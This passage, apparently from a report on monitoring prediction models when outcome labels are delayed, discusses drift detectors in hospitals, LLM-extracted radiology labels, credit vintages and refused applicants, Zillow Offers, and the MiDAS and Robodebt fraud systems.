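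A change in the mix of patients can also make a model's scores miscalibrated, even if nobody's risk has changed. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.3 both to younger patients with a 10% risk and to older patients with a 50% risk. The score is right on average while the two groups are the same size. If three-quarters of these patients are older, their average risk is 40%, but the score is still 0.3. A hospital that relies on this method should check calibration within groups of patients, and check it again whenever labels arrive.

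### Why harmless drift causes alarms

Drift tests detect differences, most of which do no harm. In the flu season above, a monitor that compared outputs would have raised an alarm even though the model's flags had become more reliable.

More data make this problem worse. The Toronto patients' ages had a standard deviation of 19.6 years. With 10,000 recent patients and a much larger comparison group, a change of just seven months in the average age is a three-standard-deviation event. Doctors would not expect a model to fail because its patients were seven months older. Running many tests also produces false alarms. A hospital that tested each of the 91 inputs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, would average four or five false alarms per round even if nothing had changed. The Toronto monitor avoids this by testing only the risk scores, so it also doesn't flag changes in inputs that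 barely affect the scores.

### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that tries to ignore harmless drift. D3M relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly make the same predictions for patients like those in the training data, but their predictions may differ for unfamiliar patients. When they differ, there is little reason to trust the model that the hospital happens to use.

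D3M works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer allows for a range of plausible models instead of a single one. The official prediction is an average over this range, and each random draw from the range serves as an alternative model.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a random group of, say, 100 patients from the training period whom the model did not learn from. They draw many alternatives and note the largest share of patients for whom any alternative differs from the official prediction. Repeating this with many groups shows what level of disagreement is normal.
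3. **Deploy.** The hospital does the same calculation for 100 new patients. It raises an alarm if the result is in the top 5% of the normal values.

For example, if disagreement was below 12% for 95% of the calibration groups and is 18% for the new patients, the alarm goes off. At this stage the hospital needs neither outcomes nor the original training data, which privacy rules may prevent it from keeping.

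Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches through every model that fits the training data well enough. With enough training data, a harmless shift sets off an alarm hardly more often than the chosen rate, here 5%. If a shift is harmful and increases the largest disagreement, a large enough group of new patients makes detection very likely. The size of that group is proportional, apart from smaller terms, to

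1/(ξ − 2ε)²,

where ε is the deployed model's normal error rate and ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between it and any alternative. If ξ is 0.3, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.10 quadruples the number of patients needed. So a hospital needs more data to monitor a poor model than a good one. With a poor model, the alternatives may even disagree as much about the old patients as about the new ones. Then D3M detects a harmful shift about as rarely as it raises a false alarm, however many patients the hospital collects.

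In practice, D3M samples from the alternatives instead of searching them all, so its guarantees hold only approximately. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on hospital records with the same task as in Toronto, predicting death within 14 days. They trained one model on patients from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the rival methods. They trained another model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with growing shares of older patients. Its accuracy fell sharply, and every method detected the shift.

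D3M is less reliable with small groups. The table shows how often three methods detected a harmful shift when each had a 10% false alarm rate. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the original training data and has to train new models during use.

| Harmful shift | Cases per check | Output-shift test | Detectron | D3M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
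| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

On the heart records, D3M's detection rate with 50 cases varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. With 20 cases the rate was 25%, lower than with 10. A hospital could not know whether its own training run had produced a good detector or a poor one. It would do better to wait for a few hundred patients, which would take weeks rather than years on most wards.

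### A limit on every label-free method

The proof that disagreement indicates a real loss of accuracy assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. No method without labels can do without some assumption of this kind. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and its model flags 240 of them. A new strain of a virus could change which patients fall ill without changing their test results on admission:

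| | Old strain | New strain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' test results | Same | Same |
| Patients flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 160 | 80 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 40 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 72% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |

A label-free monitor calculates its alarm from the test results and the flags. These are identical in the two columns, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm with the old strain, it has only a 5% chance of detecting the failure with the new one. Neither more patients nor a better algorithm would make these two chances differ.

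The three methods above get around this limit only by making assumptions. Black box shift estimation assumes that patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Confidence-based estimation assumes that the probabilities are still calibrated, and D3M assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. The simulated survey of technology workers, in which only the link between answers and treatment changed, broke the same kind of assumption. A hospital can check its assumption only by getting some labels, for example through a random audit.

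### Language models that read radiology reports

Some labels are late only because nobody has extracted them. A radiologist usually writes a report soon after a scan, but in free text, which a hospital can't compare directly with an AI system's output. Staff can record the findings by hand, but this is slow. Rule-based software is faster, but *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* cites reported error rates of up to 10% for older automatic methods.

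Language models now do this work. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to monitor a system from the company Aidoc that checks head scans for bleeding in the brain. Their study covered 332,809 scans from 37 American radiology practices over six months. The Aidoc system had flagged 13,569 of them. The article *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that the language model's labels were 99.5% accurate when checked against radiologists' readings. The model made one error, on a report that mentioned the bleeding outside the summary section.

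One error at 99.5% accuracy implies that only about 200 reports were checked. The negative predictive value of 98.8% implies that the language model had labelled about 83 of them negative. With one error in 83, the true error rate among negative labels could be as high as about 6%. Other results are weaker. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), nine language models labelled the reports of 29,766 head scans for a similar purpose, and the best two had an AUROC of 0.78. *Evaluation of Llama2 and Llama3* (2024) found that older open models could extract whether a patient had a bleed or a blood clot in the lung, but not which type. Newer models are far more capable, but a hospital still has to check the labels on its own reports, because radiologists' habits differ.

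A hospital can correct for the remaining errors with a small sample that experts have checked:

corrected error rate = error rate by machine labels on all scans + average of (error by expert label − error by machine label) in the checked sample

Suppose the machine labels suggest that an AI system was wrong on 5% of 10,000 scans. Experts check 500 of the reports, chosen at random, and find five wrong labels. Four had marked correct AI outputs as errors, and one had marked an error as correct. The average correction is −3/500, or −0.6 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 4.4%, with a 95% margin of about one percentage point either way. Without the machine labels, the experts would have to check about 1,700 reports to be as precise.

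The benefit disappears if the machine labels are poor. With 10% of them wrong, the margin would be almost three points, compared with 1.8 points if the hospital used only the 500 checked reports.

The checks also have to continue, because the measured accuracy of the AI system can change when the supplier updates the language model or radiologists adopt a new report template, even if the system itself stays the same. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered a set of radiology exam questions and, several months later, gave a different answer to 25.5% of them. GPT-4 was an early model, but the remedy still applies, which is to keep one fixed version of the labelling model and test any replacement on the same reports before switching.

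Even a label extracted perfectly from the report records the radiologist's opinion, which may be wrong. If the radiologist and the AI system both miss a bleed, the AI's output matches the label and counts as correct. If the radiologist saw the AI's result first and agreed with it because of that, the label is not independent of the AI. Experts who check only the report will find neither problem, so some of them have to review the scan itself.

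Radiology companies already use the method. In Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*, Walter Wiggins, director of clinical AI at a large American practice, described comparing report findings with AI outputs before and after launch. According to The ICE Community, the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI service extracts labels in this way from anonymised reports and collects the results centrally.

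### Monitoring several hospitals at once

Hospitals often can't share scans, which makes it hard to pool evidence of rare errors. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that analyses chest X-rays inside each hospital and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the system. The team ran two commercial AI products on 898 old X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. A result reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after the X-ray entered the system.

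FAMOS checks the images first. Software turns each X-ray into a list of numbers and measures how far those numbers are from the average X-ray's. At the first trust it flagged 78 of the 898 images, and about nine in ten of those had a visible cause, most often a badly positioned patient. The researchers set the threshold so that close to a tenth of the images would exceed it, so the number flagged means little by itself. They also don't report how many of the other images had the same faults. The check could still help find X-rays to retake.

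For the AI products' outputs, FAMOS uses a CUSUM chart that allows for each patient's age and sex. A statistical model first estimates p, the normal chance that the product reports a given finding in such a patient. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds

ln[2/(1 + p)] if the product reports the finding, and ln[1/(1 + p)] if it doesn't.

For a young patient with p = 0.1, a reported finding adds 0.60 to the sum and a clear result subtracts 0.10. For an old patient with p = 0.4, a reported finding adds 0.36, because the finding was more likely. So an influx of older patients doesn't set off the alarm by itself.

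One product set off three alarms and the other set off one, but these alarms are hard to interpret. Each finding had two charts, one for too many reports and one for too few, and each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across the two products' forty findings, the charts would produce four false alarms on average, the same number of alarms that occurred. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance. Neither supplier updated its product during the study, so the test contained no known fault for the charts to detect.

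The third check is on the people who use the AI. Four readers at each trust looked at 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. Agreement stayed level at one trust, but at the other the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session, which takes the rate from around 70% to 83% by the end. No single reader's chart crossed its limit. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the AI is right, but the study had no correct answers to show which. A hospital could find out by including X-rays on which it knows the AI is wrong, and checking whether readers accept more of its wrong findings over time.

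The platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to collect the second trust's data after that, so they lost all its results for images and AI outputs. A hospital with the same limit that learned of a missed tumour a year later would no longer have the monitoring data from that scan. Hospitals therefore need to keep monitoring records for at least as long as their slowest outcomes take to appear. Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage and automatic backups.

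### The case for guaranteed error rates

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that most monitoring of medical AI is too informal. Clinicians occasionally check average accuracy by hand, and patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. The paper proposes replacing these checks with statistical tests for which a hospital sets in advance the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real change of a given size.

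The proposal has two stages. The hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ that doctors consider acceptable. With M₀ as performance at launch and M₁ as performance now, it raises an alarm only if the evidence is strong enough to reject

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ.

Suppose accuracy was 90% at launch, the margin is five percentage points and accuracy in a recent sample is 82%. The eight-point drop exceeds the margin, but with 100 labelled cases the excess could easily be chance. At a 5% false alarm rate, the hospital needs about 440 labelled cases before 82% is low enough to reject the statement that accuracy has fallen by no more than the margin. The margin prevents alarms about trivial declines. A test for any change would raise those alarms as the data grew. Another test checks whether errors have become concentrated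 in one group of patients, which a stable average can hide.

Dolin and colleagues support their case by citing a figure that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after launch. But the review they cite, which covered 692 devices, counted those whose documents contained a prospective study after launch, which is narrower than a plan. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found that most of the FDA's public summaries did not even give the design of the study behind the clearance, so some makers may monitor their products without mentioning it there. The figure is still a fair criticism of what buyers are told, because a hospital choosing a product can't see unreported monitoring.

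The argument for fixed error rates is strongest against the alternatives that Dolin and colleagues consider. One is to update a model continually as new data arrive, but this needs a steady supply of labels, and the constant changes make it hard to reproduce a past decision or trace a fault. Another is to calculate, at each moment, the probability that a change has occurred, but this requires a reasonable initial guess about how often changes happen, which hospitals rarely have.

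The guarantees, though, hold only if the tests' assumptions do. The tests treat patients within each period as independent, but patients on a ward share staff, seasons and infections. As with CUSUM charts, this dependence can make false alarms more frequent than planned. Tests on many inputs at once also need more data to detect the same change. A hospital that runs dozens of tests has to divide its allowance of false alarms among them, which makes each one slower to detect a real fault.

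The two-stage order has a more serious weakness. If the first stage uses only inputs and outputs, it will miss the new virus strain in the example above, and the hospital will never reach the second stage, which would have revealed the failure. Dolin and colleagues include a first-stage test for such changes, but it needs labels. It is safer to label a small random sample every week, whether or not there is an alarm, and to label more when a label-free test raises one. At 50 cases a week, labeling the 440 cases in the example would take about nine weeks.

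That is possible only if someone can supply the labels within weeks. When the outcome takes longer, Dolin and colleagues suggest surrogate labels, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that surrogates are noisy and can become less reliable over time, so the hospital also has to keep comparing the 30-day figures with the 90-day figures as the latter become available.

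## Lending and house buying

A lender usually waits longer than a hospital to learn whether its predictions were right, because common definitions of default cover a year or more. *LendNova* (2026), a project that applies language models to credit risk, uses a typical definition that labels a credit card customer as delinquent if payments fall 90 days or more behind within 18 months of the account opening. Under this definition, the lender can't count anyone as a good customer until the 18 months are over.

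A lender that calculates its latest full-year default rate in December 2026 is therefore measuring cards opened between June 2024 and June 2025. Those cards are two years old on average, and a model installed in 2026 has no effect on the figure.

*PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit records, includes this delay in its test. Each model scores an applicant after learning only from loans whose outcomes were known by then, so the results show how well it ranks applicants when only a few hundred outcomes are known. But the benchmark shuffles the loans into random order, so it can't show how well a model performs when borrowers or the economy change.

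### Comparing loans of the same age

Lenders group loans by the month or year they were made and compare each group, called a vintage, with older vintages at the same age. Missed payments in the first few months serve as an early proxy for default.

Suppose a lender grants 300 loans a month. Normally 4% of borrowers default within 18 months, and 2% miss a payment in the first three. A fault in the model then raises these rates to 6% and 3%. By the 9p/d² rule, the lender needs 900 loans to detect the rise in defaults and 1,800 to detect the rise in missed payments. It grants 900 loans in three months, then waits 18 more to see whether the last borrowers default, so it detects the rise in defaults after 21 months. If it uses missed payments as a proxy, it needs six months to grant 1,800 loans but only three more to observe the last borrowers, so it can detect the fault after nine months, a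 year sooner.

Comparing the default rates of vintages of different ages is a common mistake. Young loans look safer because they have had less time to default. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing a vintage's default rate so far by its maturity, the share of eventual defaults that older vintages had reached at that age. If 4% of older loans defaulted within seven years and 1% within two, a two-year-old vintage has a maturity of 25%. A new vintage with 1.2% of defaults after two years is on course for 4.8%, a fifth higher than the rate for the older loans.

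Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Drift or Immaturity?* on 4.2 million American mortgages granted between 1999 and 2019. For each of 13 past year-ends, they trained models on what lenders knew at the time and compared the default rates predicted for the six newest vintages with what happened later.

| Treatment of recent loans in training | Typical error, 2006–2012 | Typical error, 2013–2018 |
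| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as good unless they had already defaulted | 66% | 59% |
| Left out | 78% | 116% |
| Corrected for maturity | 49% | 26% |

Leaving out recent loans gave the worst results, although it seems cautious. After 2012, the mature loan vintages were those the housing crisis had hit, so a model trained on them predicted more than twice the real default rate.

Incomplete labels also cause errors in automatic drift detectors. ADWIN, a widely used detector, discards old data when recent data look different. The newest vintage always looks different because its loans have had less time to default. Yin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, ADWIN will detect this difference and keep only the newest vintage, which has the least complete labels, so more data make its estimate worse. In the mortgage data, correcting for maturity cut ADWIN's false alarms of falling defaults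 from 15 to between 2 and 4, but ADWIN then missed more of the real changes.

### When early defaults mislead

The maturity correction assumes that new borrowers who default do so at the same pace as earlier ones. Suppose 4% of older loans default within seven years, and 0.94% default within the first two. In a newer vintage, only 3.6% will default, but those defaults happen 30% faster, so 1.01% of the loans have defaulted after two years. The correction then predicts a final default rate of 4.3%, and the lender wrongly concludes that the newer loans are riskier than the older ones.

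A slower vintage has the opposite effect, which is more dangerous because the loans look safer than they are. The lender could in principle estimate each vintage's pace from the timing of its first defaults, but Yin and colleagues calculate that a two-year-old vintage of this kind would need 58 times as many loans to match the precision of an estimate made with a known pace.

A change in the economy can also make early payments misleading. During the housing crisis, default rates changed tenfold while the most exposed vintages were still young. Even with the maturity correction, predictions were too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, because a borrower's first payments in 2006 gave no indication of later falls in house prices. Adding house-price growth and unemployment to the correction cut its error by almost half. A lender should therefore track both figures alongside early missed payments.

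The lender can also make the proxy less reliable. If it starts sending reminders before each due date, fewer people will forget their first payment, and the early figures will improve even though borrowers are no more able to afford their loans. Fraudsters who never intended to pay make the figures worse, so a rise in first-payment defaults may be a reason to improve identity checks and only weak evidence about the credit model.

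American regulators' 2011 guidance on models, available from the FDIC (2024), explicitly asked banks to use "early warning" measures soon after launch for models with long forecast horizons. These were to supplement, not replace, the full comparison with outcomes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance in April, still describes comparing predictions with outcomes but drops the early-warning passage. It also says supervisors won't criticize banks for departing from the new guidance. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), regulators withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring at the same time.

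### Refused applicants

When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid, however long the lender waits. Repayment labels are therefore selective, existing only for approved applicants, so nobody can tell which refusals were mistakes.

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications a month, and the model approves 800. A faulty update then makes it refuse 100 more people, who are no riskier than the lender's customers.

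| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 800 | 700 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 40 | 35 |
| Default rate | 5% | 5% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid (unknown to the lender) | 80 | 175 |

The default rate stays at 5%, however long the lender waits. Only the approval rate changes, falling from 80% to 70%, and the lender can see that within days. Like the recall rate in breast screening, the approval rate gives an early warning but doesn't show the cause, since a model should also refuse more people when the economy gets worse.

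The American lending platform Upstart shows how hard it is to tell whether a lending model is too cautious. In the third quarter of 2025, its models detected signs of economic trouble, approved fewer people and raised interest rates. Upstart (2025) told investors that its conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) suggested in its headline that the models had been too cautious. If they were, repayment records can't prove it, because people who got no loan have no repayments to record.

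Lenders rarely find out how many good applicants they refuse, but Monedo, an online lender, approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including to people it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those whom Monedo accepted in the normal way. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the people in the random group whom it would normally have accepted fell behind at the usual 39% rate, between 73% and 84% of the others must have fallen behind. So Monedo was right about most of the people it refused, but between one in six and one in four would have repaid.

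Testing a model only on accepted loans also makes it look better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test estimated a default rate of 1.4% among the model's preferred applicants, compared with 21% on a representative sample of applicants. The researchers propose a correction that uses the refused applicants' existing scores. They randomly assign each refused applicant an outcome, repayment or default, with the probability that the score implies, and calculate the model's accuracy on all applicants. They repeat this many times and average the results. On Monedo's data, the estimated AUROC was typically off by 0.12 when the lender ignored refused applicants, and by 0.01 with the correction.

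Drawing outcomes for refused applicants is cheap and clearly better than ignoring them. But the outcomes are drawn from a score trained on accepted loans. If the score overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people, the computer will draw too many defaults for them, and refusing them will look justified. Without Monedo's random loans, the researchers could not have shown that the correction worked on real applicants.

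### Trial approvals

A lender can get the missing repayment labels by approving a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Two in three of the loans Monedo granted at random went bad, which is a reason to limit this to applicants just below the cutoff.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 12%, and 2,000 applicants a month fall between 12% and 16%. Each month it approves 100 of them by lottery. A repaid loan earns $80 and a default costs $600. If the model is right and 14 of the 100 default, the trial costs $8,400 − $6,880 = $1,520 a month. If only eight default, the trial earns $2,560 a month, and the lender learns that it has been refusing profitable customers. Distinguishing a 14% default rate from an 8% one at three standard deviations takes about 300 loans. The lender could grant these in three months at a cost of at most about $4,600, but it would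 wait another 18 months for the last outcomes.

The lottery gave each person in the band a known one-in-20 chance of a loan, so each trial loan represents 20 applicants, and the lender can estimate how many of the people it refuses would have repaid. It can't do this if staff pick the exceptions themselves, because they will choose people who look promising for reasons that aren't in the model's data.

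Borrowers who default on a trial loan are left with a debt and a damaged credit record, which the lender's $600 does not include. A lottery also treats people with identical applications differently, though all of them would otherwise have been refused.

The law also limits trials. American mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay, and they can't suspend that duty for an experiment. The Federal Reserve notes that supervisors can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. A capped trial of small loans, with an affordability check and a written purpose, seems unlikely to count as such a practice, but large-scale lending to people the bank expects to default might. Trials therefore suit card and consumer lenders best, and a mortgage lender may have to rely on corrections like the one above.

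### A score for ageing evidence

Between one batch of labels and the next, a lender has to decide how far to trust its last results. Solozobov proposed a score for this in April 2026, in the paper that named the "blind period". It measures the state of the evidence about a model on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = A × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

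Completeness is the share of recent decisions that have labels. Freshness falls by about 2% a day as the newest labels age. Reliability is the model's measured accuracy, and representativeness is how similar current inputs are to the original ones. The penalty A cuts the whole score when completeness or reliability is too low. A score above 0.8 means the evidence is sufficient, and a score below 0.5 means it is insufficient.

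Solozobov tested the score on 590,540 online shopping payments over six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and then altered the later data. Measuring reliability normally requires labels, so a second version of the score used proxies instead. It estimated reliability from the fraud model's scores and confidence, and representativeness from the model's scores and inputs.

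| Alteration | Score with labels, day 150 | Score from proxies, day 150 | 30-day periods in which the proxies detected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.17 | 0.29 | – |
| Noise added to inputs | 0.12 | 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and labels changed | 0.04 | 0.16 | 5 of 5 |
| Labels changed only | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 |

The last row illustrates the limit on every label-free method, because the proxies produced exactly the same score as they did with no alteration.

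The perfect results in the middle rows are weaker than they look, partly because the added noise was very large. A detection also required the altered data to score at least 0.05 lower than an unaltered copy of the same month. A working lender has no unaltered copy, so it would see only a falling score, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 even on the unaltered data.

The sufficiency thresholds are also hard to meet. The fraud model's accuracy, on the measure used, never rose above 0.18. Even with complete, brand-new labels and unchanged inputs, its evidence could score at most 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.75, which is too low to count as sufficient. Solozobov says each operator has to set its own weights and thresholds. A lender would need a different freshness setting, because at a decay of 2% a day an 18-month-old label is worth almost nothing.

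A drift detector raises no alarm when the inputs are stable, and staff may take that as good news. The score adds something because it keeps falling until new labels arrive, which gives a bank's risk committee a reason to order a random audit. But completeness and freshness alone would do that, and a committee could understand "40% of loans labelled, newest label five months old" more easily than a score of 0.29. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives another reason to keep the parts separate. Across 1.37 million Lending Club loans, ordinary change over 11 years pushed a combined severity score to its maximum, but the separate measurements could still distinguish injected changes in the inputs from ordinary ones.

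### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, used price predictions to buy houses with its own money. Through Zillow Offers, it made cash offers to homeowners, then renovated and resold the homes it bought. It predicted each home's resale price, and the actual resale price was the outcome label. Zillow made a profit only if its offer was far enough below the actual resale price to cover repairs and selling costs.

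In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by early November Zillow held about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy 8,200 more. Subtracting the third quarter's purchases from that stock and adding back its sales suggests that Zillow held only about 3,150 homes at the start of July. If it sold the oldest homes first, nearly every home it sold that quarter was one it had bought before July, so the resale prices tested its spring purchases while it was buying over 100 homes a day on newer estimates. At the third quarter's sales pace, it would have needed almost ten months to sell its November stock.

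On 2 November, Zillow announced that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each home in stock. The company found the error by updating its estimates, without waiting for most of the homes to sell. But it was still committed to buying more, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It closed Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs.

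### Earlier warnings at Zillow

Zillow needed only a small number of resales to detect an error of this size. The write-down was about 8% of the average selling price. If individual resale prices miss their estimates by a standard deviation of 10%, an average shortfall of 8% reaches three standard errors after about 14 homes. The error was common, but the resale prices that could reveal it arrived late, so getting them sooner would have helped a lot.

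Zillow had several earlier signals available. A buyer agrees on a price weeks before the sale closes, and a cut in the asking price comes even earlier. Independent valuers could have checked a random sample of offers within days, though this would have tested only the estimate of a home's current value, not the forecast. Zillow also had an advantage over lenders because it could have checked many of the offers that homeowners refused. When a homeowner refuses an offer and sells to someone else, the sale price often becomes public.

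The share of owners who accept is another early signal, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and the model values half of them at $380,000 and half at $420,000. The model is right on average, but if only the owners with high offers accept, the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. A test on all homes would not reveal this overpayment, so the company has to measure the error on the homes it buys.

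Zillow could have reduced its loss by limiting how many homes it bought, even without better data. If it had bought only as many homes in the third quarter as it sold, it would have held about 6,600 fewer. At a write-down of $31,000 per home, the total would have been roughly $200 million smaller. Such a limit would work like a staged rollout, with purchases growing only as resales confirm the prices.

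Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, saying in a statement quoted by Michigan Public that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". His explanation has some merit. Homes bought in the same months face the same market, so 9,680 purchases are closer to one large bet than to 9,680 separate ones. One bad quarter therefore can't show whether the model was poor or the market turned.

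Zillow also said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, which would take too much money and make earnings too volatile, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Revenue from homes was $1.2 billion against a forecast of $1.45 billion, mainly because Zillow could not renovate and resell fast enough, according to *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (Krechevsky, 2021). A slow renovation delays the label and forces the model to predict prices further ahead.

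Management still bears responsibility. Managers who know that a forecast is uncertain can offer less or buy fewer homes, but Zillow's managers let the company's inventory of homes triple in a quarter. They believed that profit depended on scale, which gave them a reason to grow before the resale prices came in. The write-down doesn't show how much of the overpayment came from estimates that were too high and how much from offers that left too little margin. To separate the two, a company has to record the model's estimate, any adjustment by staff and the final offer for every home, and compare each with the resale price.

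## Automated accusations of benefit fraud

A refused borrower can't prove that they would have repaid a loan, but someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud can often disprove the accusation with a few payslips. A government agency can therefore find out within weeks whether its accusations are right. Yet agencies in Michigan and Australia made false accusations by computer for years because they didn't look for this evidence or didn't act on it.

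Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt both ran on fixed rules written by people rather than learned models. The feedback problem is the same, because an agency that treats an accusation as correct until someone overturns it doesn't learn whether it was right about people who never contest it. Like the first Epic sepsis model, both systems were wrong from the start, so a control chart would have shown no change. But fixed rules repeat the same mistake for everyone in the same position, which helps monitoring because one carefully examined case can reveal thousands of others.

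### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013 at a cost of $47 million. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used it to identify fraud and impose penalties, often without any staff member looking at the file.

In late 2016 the agency re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the computer had flagged, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). After pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, it went on to review every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

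| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The total that news outlets reported as 44,000 people is a count of cases, and some people had more than one. The agency began refunding $20.8 million.

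A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later learned that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. MiDAS also had a fault in importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The 44% in the second row suggests that adding an investigator is not enough if the investigator starts from the computer's accusation.

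The judges who heard appeals and the agency, which lost most of them, were probably the first to have evidence of these errors. In February 2016 the state auditor found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). By then the agency had stopped making fully automatic findings. Few cases had reached a judge, partly because the agency had not properly notified people in 2014 that it was accusing them, so they missed the deadline to appeal.

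The agency's penalty and interest fund was another signal. It grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. That growth doesn't prove the penalties were wrong, but it was a good reason to check a few files, which an agency has less incentive to do when it keeps the penalties.

In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to make its reforms binding, including the end of automatic fraud findings. In autumn 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, seven years after the automatic findings ended.

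### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

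Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and lives on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the computer infers that they hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the supposed debt is

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850,

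and the department could add a 10% penalty. The person owes nothing. To prove it, they might have needed payslips from five years earlier.

Human Services began robodebt with a trial in 2015, and the government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion of debts, according to the official inquiry, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The 2020 settlement with victims was worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily (2023). Payments are continuing, and in September 2026 the government said that compensation for about 125,000 people would be tax-free, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

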